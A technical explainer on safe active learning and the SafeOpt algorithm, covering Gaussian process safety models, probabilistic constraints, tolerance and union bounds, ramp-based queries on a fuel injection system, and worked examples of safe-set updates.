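# Safe active learning and SafeOpt: choosing measurements under unknown safety constraints with Gaussian processes

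## The problem and the Gaussian process model

Safe active learning is a method for choosing measurements on a system when some settings would cause harm and nobody knows beforehand which ones. An algorithm fits a statistical model to the readings so far, picks the next setting from those that are probably safe under the model, and refits the model with the new reading. Each reading also gives information about nearby settings, so the region the algorithm can choose from tends to grow during a run. A closely related family of methods, which began with the SafeOpt algorithm, uses the same cycle to find the best safe setting. Typical uses are engine calibration, robot control and medical stimulation, where measurements are slow or expensive and a bad one can break a machine or hurt a patient.

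### A fuel system with an unknown boundary

In a high-pressure fuel injection system, the pressure in the rail determines how much fluid leaves the outlets. That pressure depends on two inputs, an actuation signal and the speed of an external engine. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) set out to learn a model that predicts the pressure from those inputs. This requires data from many input combinations, some of which raise the pressure enough to damage the hardware. The pressure limit was known to be 18 MPa, but it was not known which inputs would exceed it, because the limit applies to a measured output and an operator can only set inputs.

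Testing only near one trusted setting would reveal little about the rest of the range, while testing the whole range evenly would include the dangerous combinations. Zimmer and colleagues started with 25 short runs around a point that a domain expert had picked as safe. Their algorithm then planned 250 more runs one at a time, using the readings from all earlier runs. The system cut short any run that exceeded the limit and counted it as unsafe.

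The injection system has since become a standard test case. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) and *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2026) both use it. The 2026 paper adds a second engine problem, built on measurements that Bosch published. The task is to learn engine roughness as a function of engine speed, load and air-fuel ratio while keeping the exhaust manifold temperature within bounds. This is the general case, in which the quantity to learn differs from the quantity that determines safety.

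### The problem in symbols

Let x stand for one setting of the inputs, and X for the bounded set of settings under consideration. There is an unknown function f to learn and an unknown safety function q, and x is safe when q(x) ≥ 0. A measurement at x returns two noisy readings,

y = f(x) + ε  and  z = q(x) + ε′,

where ε and ε′ are random errors. The experimenter begins with a small set of initial data from inputs known to be safe, and has a budget of T further queries. The task, as Li and colleagues state it, is to choose those T inputs one after another so that the readings y make for a good model of f, while the safety readings z all stay at or above zero with high probability.

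The threshold of zero is a convention, and any limit fits it. With p for the rail pressure in MPa, z = 18 − p would do. Zimmer and colleagues chose a curved version,

z = 1 − exp((p − 18)/λ),

where the constant λ sets how steeply z falls near the limit. Take λ = 1 MPa for illustration. A pressure of 17 MPa then gives z = 0.63, and 19 MPa gives −1.72, while every pressure below about 13 MPa gives a value within one hundredth of 1. The scale is fine near the boundary and coarse far below it, where precision hardly matters for safety.

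A system may have several limits, each with its own safety function. *Automated and Risk-Aware Engine Control Calibration Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2025), for instance, puts upper bounds on both the peak pressure and the steepest rise in pressure. The safety constraint can also apply to f itself, as in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SafeOpt. One of its applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury. The aim is to find the stimulus with the best response without ever applying one whose response falls below a threshold h, so q(x) = f(x) − h.

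The input x can also represent more than a static setting. In the injection system, one query is a ramp, which changes the inputs in a straight line from their current values to a new end point. Five measurements are taken along the ramp, and the constraint applies to all of it. In controller tuning, surveyed in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), x is a list of controller parameters, and one query is a complete experiment in which that controller runs the machine.

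Sui and colleagues point out that the problem is hopeless without further assumptions. We would have no place to begin, and we could infer nothing from a safe reading at one input about any other. Their method therefore assumes that at least one safe starting input is known and that similar inputs have similar values. The field usually uses Gaussian processes to make the second assumption quantitative.

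### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The distribution before any data come in is the prior. It is defined by a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Most authors rescale their readings and set the prior mean to zero.

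The assumption that similar inputs have similar values sits in the kernel. Zimmer and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel, which in its simplest form is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, s² is the prior variance of the function, and ℓ is the lengthscale, which determines how far from a measured input the reading is still informative. The function's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 if the inputs are one lengthscale apart, 0.14 at two lengthscales, and 0.01 at three. In practice each input coordinate usually gets its own lengthscale, since a pressure may respond sharply to one coordinate and hardly at all to another.

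The model also needs a noise variance, τ², for the random error in each measurement. When τ² is above zero, the fitted curve does not have to pass through every data point, and two measurements at the same input may differ.

Conditioning the prior on data gives the posterior, which is again Gaussian at every input. Suppose there are n safety readings and the prior mean is zero. The posterior mean μ(x) and the posterior variance σ²(x) of q at an input x are then

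μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ **z**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c(x).

Here **z** is the column of the n readings, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, and I is the n-by-n identity matrix. The column c(x) holds the n kernel values between x and each measured input, and ᵀ turns it into a row. The model of f uses the same formulas with the y readings in place of the z readings and a kernel suited to f. Predicting a future noisy reading instead of the function itself adds τ² to the variance.

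The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at its prior value, k(x, x), and shrinks by an amount that depends on how strongly x correlates with the measured inputs. For example, suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only reading so far is z = 0.8.

| Distance from the measured input | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
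| 0 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Half a lengthscale | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Two lengthscales | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Half a lengthscale away, the prediction has barely changed, but the uncertainty is almost five times as large. Two lengthscales away, the model has almost returned to its prior.

Once the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, the variance σ²(x) depends only on where the measurements are taken, not on the readings, so an algorithm can calculate how much a query would reduce the uncertainty before making it. The mean does depend on the readings, and far from all data it returns to the prior mean. If a safety model has a prior mean of zero, unexplored inputs are therefore predicted to lie on the safety boundary, with even odds of being unsafe, and the algorithm does not query them until nearby readings improve the odds. For problems in which the centre of the domain is safe, Li and colleagues mention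 using a prior mean that is positive in the middle and drops below zero towards the edges.

### Fitting the hyperparameters

The prior variance, the lengthscales and the noise variance are the hyperparameters of the model. The standard procedure looks for the values under which the readings already in hand are most probable. That probability is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm for a zero-mean GP is

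log p(**z**) = −½ **z**ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ **z** − ½ log det(K + τ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

A numerical optimiser adjusts the hyperparameters, which changes K, until this quantity stops rising. The first term measures how well the readings agree with the prior, and the second, which contains the determinant, penalises flexibility. The maximum lies between very short and very long lengthscales. A very short lengthscale can fit almost any readings, but it spreads the probability over so many possible data sets that the actual one receives little. A very long lengthscale has a small penalty but does badly on the first term when neighbouring readings differ by more than the noise can explain.

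A run of safe queries always starts with few readings, and Stenger and colleagues warn that maximum likelihood estimates of the hyperparameters can be poor with so little data. They write that the common remedy is a hyperprior, a probability distribution over plausible hyperparameter values. The optimiser then maximises the product of the hyperprior and the marginal likelihood, which keeps the estimates from becoming extreme.

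Errors in the safety model's hyperparameters can compromise safety as well as accuracy. Suppose that q in the example above varies twice as fast as the fitted lengthscale implies. Half a fitted lengthscale from the reading, the correct posterior mean is then 0.48 and the correct standard deviation is 0.80, but the misfitted model gives 0.70 and 0.48. Because its mean is too high and its standard deviation too low, the algorithm will query inputs that it should avoid. Zimmer and colleagues refitted the hyperparameters after every run on the injection system, so later data could correct early errors.

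### The loop

With the two models in place, conventional safe active learning repeats four steps:

1. Fit one GP to the y readings, as a model of f, and another to the z readings, as a model of q.
2. Among the inputs that satisfy the safety constraint, find the one with the highest acquisition score.
3. Measure the system at that input and record y and z.
4. Add the new readings to the data and return to step 1.

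The loop ends when the budget of T queries is spent, and the experimenter fits a final model of f to everything collected. Step 2 is a constrained optimisation problem. After t queries, the next input is

xₜ₊₁ = argmax a(x) over all x in X, subject to P(z(x) ≥ 0 | safety readings so far) ≥ 1 − γ.

The acquisition function a(x) scores how useful a measurement at x would be, and the simplest one is the posterior variance of f at x. The constraint comes from the model of q. Its safety tolerance γ is the largest probability of an unsafe result that the experimenter accepts for a single query, often 0.05.

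The formula uses the model of f only to score inputs and the safety model only to decide which inputs are allowed. An input cannot be queried while its probability of being safe is below 1 − γ, even if its score is ten times that of any other input. However, a query made only to learn about f also returns a safety measurement, which can make the constraint allow inputs that it ruled out one step earlier.

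### Safe learning, safe optimisation and constrained optimisation

Safe active learning aims to learn a model of f that is accurate across the whole safe region. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer, 2024) describes such a model as useful as a digital twin, which is a computer model that stands in for the real machine, and for analysing worst cases later. Safe Bayesian optimisation aims only to find the safe input with the highest f. It need not measure in a region where f is clearly low, unless doing so would help show that more inputs are safe. Both methods use the same loop and safety constraint, but different acquisition functions.

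Constrained Bayesian optimisation also models an unknown constraint with a GP, but trials may violate the constraint as long as the final answer satisfies it. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller tuned to save energy. The tuning needs a bound on the tracking error, because otherwise the best solution would be to set every gain to zero and do nothing. A trial that exceeds the bound does no damage, but its gains are not acceptable as the final answer.

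Constrained optimisation and safe methods use the probability of satisfying the constraint differently. Constrained optimisation often scores a candidate by multiplying that probability by the expected improvement, the average amount by which a measurement would beat the best result so far. Suppose one candidate has an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of meeting the constraint, and another has an expected improvement of 2 and a 99% chance. Their scores are 3 and 1.98, so the algorithm tries the first. A safe method with a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least a 95% chance of meeting the constraint, so it excludes the first candidate.

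*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes feasibility constraints from safety constraints by the consequences of violating them. Violating a feasibility constraint makes a solution useless in practice but has no serious effect, while violating a safety constraint breaks the equipment or injures someone. An input can be feasible but unsafe, or infeasible but safe. As a middle ground, the paper describes a failure budget, which is a fixed number of unsafe evaluations after which the run has failed. The budget can be fairly large when a failure only means that a computationally demanding simulation has crashed, but it is zero in much of the safe optimisation literature. The same temperature limit on a chemical reactor could therefore call for constrained optimisation in a simulator and safe optimisation in the plant.

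### Two founding papers

Two groups independently published the two safe methods in 2015. Sui and colleagues presented SafeOpt in July, and Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues presented *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* in September. Schreiter's group intended their method for systems such as combustion engines and gas turbines, where the number of measurements is limited and critical regions must be avoided. They tested it on a simpler problem, balancing an inverted pendulum, and derived an upper bound on the method's probability of failure.

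SafeOpt judges safety from confidence bounds on a measured value, whereas Schreiter and colleagues used a GP classifier, which sorts inputs into safe and unsafe. For the injection system, Zimmer and colleagues adopted the formulation with a safety reading z, which fits a regression model instead of a classifier and so uses how close each measurement came to the limit. A classifier can still be used when there is no such reading, for example when the only information from a failed experiment is that it failed.

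## What it means for a query to be probably safe

A candidate input x qualifies as a query if

P(q(x) ≥ 0 | data) ≥ 1 − γ,

where the data are the safety readings so far. The safety function q is fixed, so nothing about it is random. The probability describes how uncertain the GP is about q, and it is only as reliable as the GP.

### The constraint as a margin

Because the posterior of q at x is Gaussian, the probability of safety depends only on how many standard deviations σ(x) the mean μ(x) lies above zero:

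P(q(x) ≥ 0 | data) = Φ(μ(x) / σ(x)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since Φ is increasing, the probability reaches 1 − γ exactly when

μ(x) − cσ(x) ≥ 0, with c = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ).

A tolerance of 0.05 gives c = 1.645, and the round value c = 2 corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.023. Schillinger's doctoral thesis on measuring combustion engines, *Safe and Dynamic Design of Experiments* (2019), uses this form of the constraint. His experiments typically required a safety probability of 99% (c = 2.33) or 50% (c = 0). With c = 0, the standard deviation drops out, and the algorithm may query any input whose predicted mean is not negative.

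The tolerance affects how far from a measured input the constraint permits a query. The table gives the greatest permitted distance for the earlier example of a single reading, z = 0.8, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01.

| Tolerance γ | c | Farthest permitted query |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.645 | 0.45 lengthscales |
| 0.023 | 2 | 0.37 lengthscales |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.32 lengthscales |
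| 0.00125 | 3.02 | 0.24 lengthscales |

Making the tolerance forty times stricter roughly halves the step. A tolerance of γ = 0.5 would allow queries anywhere in the domain after this one reading, because the posterior mean stays slightly above zero at every distance. Zimmer and colleagues guard against this by giving the safety GP a prior mean of −2 and a prior standard deviation of 1. An input far from all data then has a 2.3% chance of being safe, which is too low for even a loose tolerance.

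No formula sets γ. Glass and colleagues suggest that it should depend on how much harm a violation would do, since one that only wastes time justifies a looser limit than one that wrecks the system.

### The true value and the noisy reading

The loop described earlier applied the constraint to the safety reading z, while the formula above applies it to the true value q(x). For the reading, the noise variance τ² has to be included:

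P(z(x) ≥ 0 | data) = Φ(μ(x) / √(σ²(x) + τ²)).

Whenever the mean is positive, the reading z is less likely than the true value q to be at or above zero. For example, if μ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the true value is safe with probability 97.7%, but the reading is at or above zero with probability only 92.1%. At a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm may therefore query this input under the constraint on q but not under the constraint on z. This difference remains however much data the algorithm collects. As σ shrinks towards zero, the constraint on q allows queries right up to the boundary, whereas the constraint on z still requires a mean of at least 1.645τ.

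The right version depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes from the sensor, a low reading at a safe setting does no damage, so the relevant probability is the one for q. If the pressure itself fluctuates from one engine cycle to the next, a bad fluctuation is itself harmful, so the constraint should account for it.

Papers do not always distinguish the probability that the safety value q is nonnegative from the probability that a noisy reading of it is. Zimmer and colleagues write their constraint in terms of safety readings but leave the noise variance out of the covariance, so their formula gives the probability for q. The difference matters in one of their simulations, where the safety function peaks at 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. About one reading in six is negative even at the safest input, so a 95% constraint on the readings would forbid every input.

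### From one query to a whole run

The tolerance limits the risk of a single query. Suppose a run has 40 queries, each independently safe with probability 95%. The probability that all 40 are safe is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the expected number of unsafe queries is two.

Forty queries at exactly 95% is the worst case the constraint allows, since an input deep inside the safe region may have a probability of being safe very close to 1. The worst case is still plausible, because acquisition functions usually favour inputs far from the existing data, where the safety model is also uncertain. The search therefore often selects inputs at the 95% limit.

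The standard remedy uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. Setting γ = 0.05/40 = 0.00125 is enough to keep the risk over 40 queries below 5%, and it raises c to about 3.02. If the failures were independent, γ = 0.00128 would be enough, so the union bound is only slightly conservative in that case.

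In practice the failures are rarely independent. All the queries measure the same function q, and neighbouring queries rely on the same readings and hyperparameters. If the fitted lengthscale is too long, the model is overconfident about all of them, and unsafe results come in clusters. The queries also depend on one another because the algorithm advances after a high safety reading and retreats after a low one. The union bound still holds, because it only requires that each query is unsafe with probability at most γ when the algorithm chooses it.

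Zimmer and colleagues' safety theorem uses this argument. For N further queries and an acceptable risk δ over all of them, it sets the tolerance γ to δ/N. For the 250 queries on the injection system and δ = 0.05, γ would be 0.0002. The theorem assumes that the initial data are enough for the GP's uncertainty about q to be accurate, meaning that for every ν, the true value lies within ν standard deviations of the mean as often as a Gaussian distribution implies.

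This assumption has to hold at the inputs the algorithm picks, not just on average. In a note to the proof, Zimmer and colleagues point out that q is deterministic but its value at the next query is random, because past readings determine where that query will be. Suppose the constraint permits 1,000 candidate inputs and 50 of them are unsafe, which matches the promised 5%. If those 50 lie along the edge of the permitted region and the acquisition function prefers uncertain inputs, far more than 5% of the queries may be unsafe. SafeOpt's guarantee avoids this problem because it relies on confidence bounds that hold for all inputs and all steps at once.

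### Several limits at once

When a system has several constraints, a query has to satisfy all of them. If each of two constraints holds with probability 95% and the two models are independent, the probability that both hold is about 90%. The union bound still applies if the tolerance is divided among the constraints as well as the queries. For two constraints, 40 queries and a total tolerance of 5%, each constraint gets γ = 0.05/80 = 0.000625 at each query, and c rises to about 3.23. Because c grows slowly, each additional constraint requires only a little more caution, though it also needs its own GP.

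Schillinger avoids the extra models by merging the limits before fitting. He rescales each monitored quantity so that it equals 1 at its lowest expected value and 0 at its limit, then takes the minimum:

z = min over i of (limitᵢ − readingᵢ) / (limitᵢ − lowestᵢ).

A single GP and a single constraint are then enough. But the minimum has a kink wherever a different limit becomes the tightest, and a GP with a Gaussian kernel assumes a smooth function.

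The scaling also affects how the algorithm explores. Schillinger notes that if the safety function crosses zero steeply, the constraint permits queries close to the boundary, so exploration is fast but more likely to overshoot when the hyperparameters are wrong. If it crosses gradually, queries stay further from the boundary until more data arrive. The experimenter must choose the scale before the run, without knowing the shape of q.

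### When the system returns only labels

Some systems give a numerical safety reading over only part of their range. Schillinger's example is enriching an engine's fuel mixture to protect its components, while a lambda sensor measures the air-fuel ratio. Between lambda values of about 0.7 and 1, the reading shows how close the engine is to its limit. At 1 the engine is safe, but the reading does not show by how much. Below 0.68 the engine could stall.

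Schreiter and colleagues designed their classifier for this kind of mixed data. It models a function that plays the role of q, using numerical values between −1 and 1 where the system supplies them and labels elsewhere, +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. Because a label gives only the function's sign, the posterior is no longer Gaussian and the regression formulas do not apply. The method therefore uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. With the mean and standard deviation from this approximation, the constraint μ − cσ ≥ 0 works as before. The acquisition function is the simplest one, the posterior variance of f.

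In the pendulum test, each query was a control policy for holding the pendulum up, so the algorithm explored controllers instead of machine settings. The accompanying upper bound on the probability of failure assumes the hyperparameters are known. Schreiter later treated static and transient experiments separately in *Data-efficient and safe learning with Gaussian processes* (2020) and derived a failure bound for these methods under what he calls reasonable assumptions.

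Schillinger applied the method to a real fuel supply system and found that the hyperparameters are generally unknown in practice. With little data, the fitted lengthscale of the safety model often came out too long. In an artificial example with three training points, the model greatly overestimated the safe region. On the fuel system, he therefore capped the fitted lengthscale at a multiple of a rule-of-thumb value and raised the cap as data accumulated. This value comes from the average rate at which a GP with a Gaussian kernel and lengthscale ℓ crosses zero from below, which is 1/(2πℓ) per unit of distance. In one dimension, the safe region may lie at the left end of the range, in the middle or at the right end, and two of these three arrangements have one upward crossing. Setting the expected number of upward crossings to 2/3 gives a lengthscale of about a quarter of the input range.

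A run that starts at a very safe point may return only safe labels at first, and maximising the marginal likelihood does not work when all the labels belong to one class. Unsafe labels carry little information because they don't show how far the safety function is below zero. After an unsafe result, the classifier can estimate that the function is only slightly below zero at that input and rate a point right next to it as safe. The failed query also adds no data to the model of f, so the acquisition function still favours the same spot. In one of Schillinger's simulations, the algorithm made five unsafe queries in a row, all close together, before it reached a safe one.

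For his own applications, he replaced the classifier with ordinary GP regression. In a controller-tuning task, he recorded every unsafe result as −0.1. This violates the assumption of Gaussian noise, as he acknowledges, but it gives an exact posterior and performed well. A more negative value makes exploration more cautious.

### Safety along a path

A machine passes through intermediate settings on its way to each new one, and these can be dangerous even when the new setting is safe. Schillinger's implementation returns the machine to a known safe point after each measurement and checks both the next query and the path to it from that point. If the search finds no permitted input, the algorithm measures at a random point near the safe one.

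Zimmer and colleagues use a path, specifically a ramp, as the query. They model how the injection system changes over time, so each input to the GP contains the engine speed now and at the three previous steps, and the actuation signal now, one step ago and three steps ago. The same speed and actuation can therefore be safe when the system approaches them slowly but unsafe when it approaches them fast.

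For a ramp through m points x₁, …, xₘ, the constraint becomes a joint one:

P(q(x₁) ≥ 0, …, q(xₘ) ≥ 0 | data) > 1 − γ.

Checking each point separately does not give the probability that the whole ramp is safe. If each of five points is safe with probability 95%, the ramp is safe with probability 77% if the points are independent and 95% if they are perfectly correlated. Neighbouring points on a ramp have correlated values, so the probability usually lies between these two. Computing it requires integrating an m-dimensional Gaussian density over the region where every coordinate is positive, and this integral generally has no closed form. Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw many samples of q along the ramp from the posterior and compute the fraction that never drop below zero.

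The group's 2024 clarification corrects the theorem about learning but leaves the safety theorem unchanged. The algorithm selects the ramp about which the model of f is most uncertain, as measured by the determinant of the predictive covariance matrix. In 2018, Zimmer and colleagues stated that, for arbitrary ramps, the average determinant falls towards zero at a rate of log(n)^(d+1)/n, where n is the number of ramps and d is the input dimension. The proof compares the chosen ramp with its alternatives at each step, but the algorithm can choose only ramps that begin at the current position. The corrected theorem therefore covers only comparison ramps that have the same starting points as the chosen ones.

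The clarification also replaces plots that contained inconsistencies. For the main comparison on the injection system, it changes the stated tolerance from 0.5 to 0.8. By the paper's definition, a ramp then qualified if the model gave it more than a 20% chance of being safe. Over five repetitions, the active method learned the pressure model and covered the safe region faster than random selection among ramps that met the same constraint. This result is evidence of faster learning but provides little evidence that the method avoids damage, because with 250 ramps at a tolerance of 0.8, the union bound on the probability of any unsafe ramp exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

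### Replacing most of the samples with a bound

A stricter tolerance γ requires more samples. When the true probability of failure is close to γ, an estimate from M samples has a relative error of about 1/√(Mγ). A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 2,000 samples at γ = 0.05, 100,000 at γ = 0.001, and 500,000 at γ = 0.0002, the value required by the union bound for 250 ramps. The search repeats this calculation for every candidate ramp.

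*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, by Jörn Tebbe and colleagues, offers two ways to reduce the number of samples. One is to sample in batches, starting with 100 and doubling the total each time. Sampling stops once a confidence interval for the failure probability lies entirely on one side of γ, so clearly safe and clearly unsafe ramps need few samples. If a ramp is still undecided when the budget runs out, the algorithm treats it as unsafe.

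The other way avoids estimating rare events at all. Let μₜ and σₜ be the posterior mean and standard deviation of q at position t along the ramp, and let Zₜ be a random version of q drawn from the posterior. The means must all be positive, since otherwise the probability of failure is at least one half. Define

Xₜ = (μₜ − Zₜ) / μₜ.

This is the shortfall of q relative to its predicted value. It averages zero everywhere and reaches 1 exactly where q falls to zero, so the ramp is unsafe if the largest value of Xₜ along it, the supremum, is 1 or more. Let m̃ be the median of that supremum, and let σ̃ be the largest value of σₜ/μₜ on the ramp. The Borell-TIS inequality, a general result about the suprema of Gaussian processes, then implies that

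P(ramp unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m̃) / σ̃), provided that m̃ ≤ 1.

For a one-point ramp, the median m̃ is zero and the formula reduces to the exact probability for a single query. On a longer ramp, the median is positive and measures how much the additional points add to the risk. For example, suppose the mean is at least four standard deviations above zero everywhere, so that σ̃ = 0.25, and the median is also 0.25. The bound is then 1 − Φ(3), or about 0.00135, compared with 0.00003 for the riskiest point alone.

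The bound needs fewer samples because it relies on the median. Half of all samples fall on either side of the median, so a modest number is enough to estimate it well, however strict the tolerance. In a one-dimensional test, the bound came close to an estimate from a million samples. The bound is conservative, though, and can reject a ramp that is safe enough. Tebbe and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that runs both methods on the same samples and uses the bound only to accept ramps.

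The bound also requires that q along the path be Gaussian, which rules out some dynamic models. Glass and colleagues use a GP for the unknown right-hand side of a differential equation, and a query is an initial state. Solving the equation generally turns Gaussian uncertainty about the right-hand side into non-Gaussian uncertainty about the state. Their algorithm draws functions from the GP, solves the equation for each, and counts the solutions that stay within the limits in every dimension at every time point checked. In a simulated oscillator whose two coordinates had to stay between −4 and 4, the algorithm learned a good model from two or three measurements, while random selection needed many more.

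Tebbe and colleagues gave each method the same computing time on Himmelblau's function (a simulated two-dimensional surface) and on the injection system. The table shows averages over ten runs at γ = 0.001. Coverage is the share of the domain that the model correctly classifies as safe or unsafe.

| Method | Simulation: ramps | Coverage | Unsafe points | Injection system: ramps | Coverage | Unsafe points |
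|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | 10.6 | 44% | 0 | 12.5 | 50% | 1.2 |
| Adaptive sampling | 31.4 | 65% | 0 | 94.9 | 56% | 6.1 |
| Median bound | 59.1 | 79% | 0.1 | 131.1 | 61% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 64.6 | 75% | 0.3 | 134.3 | 62% | 10.8 |

In the simulation, the hybrid's prediction error was half that of fixed sampling. On the injection system, the hybrid completed more than ten times as many ramps as fixed sampling, but its error was only 7% lower. Part of the speed gain comes from the slow baseline, since fixed sampling used 409,600 samples per check in the simulation and about 3.3 million on the injection system, whatever the tolerance. Adaptive sampling is the fairer comparison. The hybrid completed about twice as many ramps as adaptive sampling in the simulation and 1.4 times as many on the injection system.

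The counts of unsafe points on the injection system are harder to reconcile with the constraint. At a tolerance of γ = 0.001, a run of 134 ramps should contain 0.13 unsafe ramps on average. The hybrid recorded 10.8 unsafe points per run, which means about two unsafe ramps even if the points came in groups of five. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, from γ = 0.1 to 0.001, reduced the number of unsafe points per ramp only from 0.13 (9.1 points in 73 ramps) to 0.08. The counts varied widely between runs, but the excess is too large to be explained by sampling error, which the method's theorems keep small. The more likely cause is that the GP's kernel and hyperparameters do not describe the rail pressure well enough for its predicted risk of 0.1% to be accurate.

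## How the estimated safe set is updated after each measurement

The estimated safe set is the set of inputs that the algorithm may query next. Write Sₙ for this set after n safety readings, and μₙ(x) and σₙ(x) for the posterior mean and standard deviation of q at that stage. Applying the margin form of the constraint to every input gives the pointwise rule:

Sₙ = {x in X : μₙ(x) − cσₙ(x) ≥ 0}, with c = Φ⁻¹(1 − γ).

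A new reading changes the mean and standard deviation at all nearby inputs, so the algorithm must repeat the test everywhere. The pointwise rule does not depend on earlier sets, so an input that passed the test at one step can fail it at the next. Under SafeOpt's original rule, inputs never leave the set once they have been added.

### A worked example

Let the candidate inputs be 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 2. The safety model has a prior mean of 0 and a Gaussian kernel with variance 1 and lengthscale 1, so k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The noise variance is 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.05, which makes c = 1.645. Only x = 0 is known to be safe, and the first reading there is z = 1.

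With one reading, the formulas for the posterior reduce to

μ₁(x) = k(x, 0) / 1.01  and  σ₁²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)² / 1.01.

At x = 0.5, the kernel value is exp(−0.125) = 0.882. The mean is therefore 0.882/1.01 = 0.874, and the variance is 1 − 0.779/1.01 = 0.229, giving a standard deviation of 0.478. The mean lies 1.83 standard deviations above zero, so the probability of safety is 0.966.

| Input x | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of being safe |
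|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.100 | > 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.947 | 0.308 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.914 | 0.395 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.478 | 0.966 |
| 0.6 | 0.827 | 0.556 | 0.931 |

The estimated safe set runs from 0 to 0.5. It excludes 0.6 because the uncertainty there is too large, even though the mean is still high. If the acquisition function favours uncertain inputs, the next query is 0.5, at the edge of the set.

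With fixed hyperparameters, there is no need to start again from the full formulas after each reading. If the next reading is z\* at x\*, the update is

μₙ₊₁(x) = μₙ(x) + g(x) (z\* − μₙ(x\*))

σ²ₙ₊₁(x) = σ²ₙ(x) − g(x) kₙ(x, x\*),

where g(x) = kₙ(x, x\*) / (σ²ₙ(x\*) + τ²). Here kₙ(x, x\*) is the posterior covariance between q(x) and q(x\*), and the factor g(x) is the change in the prediction at x per unit of surprise at x\*.

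If the reading at x\* = 0.5 is 0.8, slightly below the predicted 0.874, the update at x = 0.9 starts with the posterior covariance between the two inputs, which is 0.923 − 0.667 × 0.882/1.01 = 0.340. Dividing this by 0.229 + 0.01 = 0.239 gives g = 1.425. The mean at 0.9 falls from 0.660 after the first reading to 0.660 − 1.425 × 0.074 = 0.555. The variance falls from 0.560 to 0.560 − 1.425 × 0.340 = 0.075, which gives a standard deviation of 0.273. The probability of safety is now 0.979, so 0.9 joins the set. The same calculation for x = 1 gives a mean of 0.492, a standard deviation of 0.340 and a probability of 0.926, which is too low.

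The next table repeats the test for two worse readings at 0.5. The standard deviations are the same in all three cases.

| Input x | New standard deviation | P(safe) after z = 0.8 | P(safe) after z = 0.2 | P(safe) after z = 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.088 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | > 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.646 |
| 0.6 | 0.122 | > 0.999 | 0.742 | 0.121 |
| 0.9 | 0.273 | 0.979 | 0.137 | 0.016 |
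| 1.0 | 0.340 | 0.926 | 0.123 | 0.021 |

A reading of 0.8 extends the set to 0.9. A reading of 0.2 leaves the set unchanged because, although the model's uncertainty at 0.6 is now much smaller, the predicted value there is only 0.08. A reading of 0.0 lowers the mean at 0.5 to 0.037 and removes 0.5 from the set, which then ends at 0.4.

Solving the same equations for the reading shows that a reading above about 0.31 adds at least one input to the set, and one below about 0.13 removes the input 0.5. Before the measurement, the model predicts a reading of 0.874 with a standard deviation of 0.489, including noise. Under this prediction, the set has an 88% chance of growing, a 6% chance of staying the same, and a 6% chance of shrinking.

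These figures apply to the true value q(x). Li and colleagues instead place the constraint on the noisy reading. Under that constraint, a reading of 0.2 would be enough to remove the point 0.5 from the safe set, because the chance of a nonnegative reading there is 94.9%, just below the required level.

The starting input also needs some margin. Had the first reading been 0.2 instead of 1, the set would have contained only x = 0, and the algorithm could only have measured there again. Three readings of 0.2 at x = 0 would reduce the uncertainty enough to add x = 0.1 to the set, but two would not. Sui and colleagues likewise describe SafeOpt's safe set as sometimes staying the same for several measurements and expanding only when enough evidence has accumulated. However, if the true value at the starting input is exactly zero, repeated measurements cannot provide a margin.

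### The SafeOpt rule: intersected intervals and a slope limit

SafeOpt's original rule intersects each new confidence interval for q with the earlier ones, then uses a limit on the slope of q to extend the safe set to nearby points.

After n readings, the model gives each input the confidence interval

Qₙ(x) = [μₙ(x) − βσₙ(x), μₙ(x) + βσₙ(x)],

where the scaling factor β sets the width. SafeOpt intersects this interval with all the earlier ones:

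Cₙ(x) = Cₙ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₙ(x).

C₀(x) contains all values from zero upwards if x is in the initial safe set S₀, and all real numbers otherwise. Let lₙ(x) be the lower end of Cₙ(x). Because each new confidence interval is intersected with the previous ones, lₙ(x) is the highest lower bound for x so far, so it never decreases.

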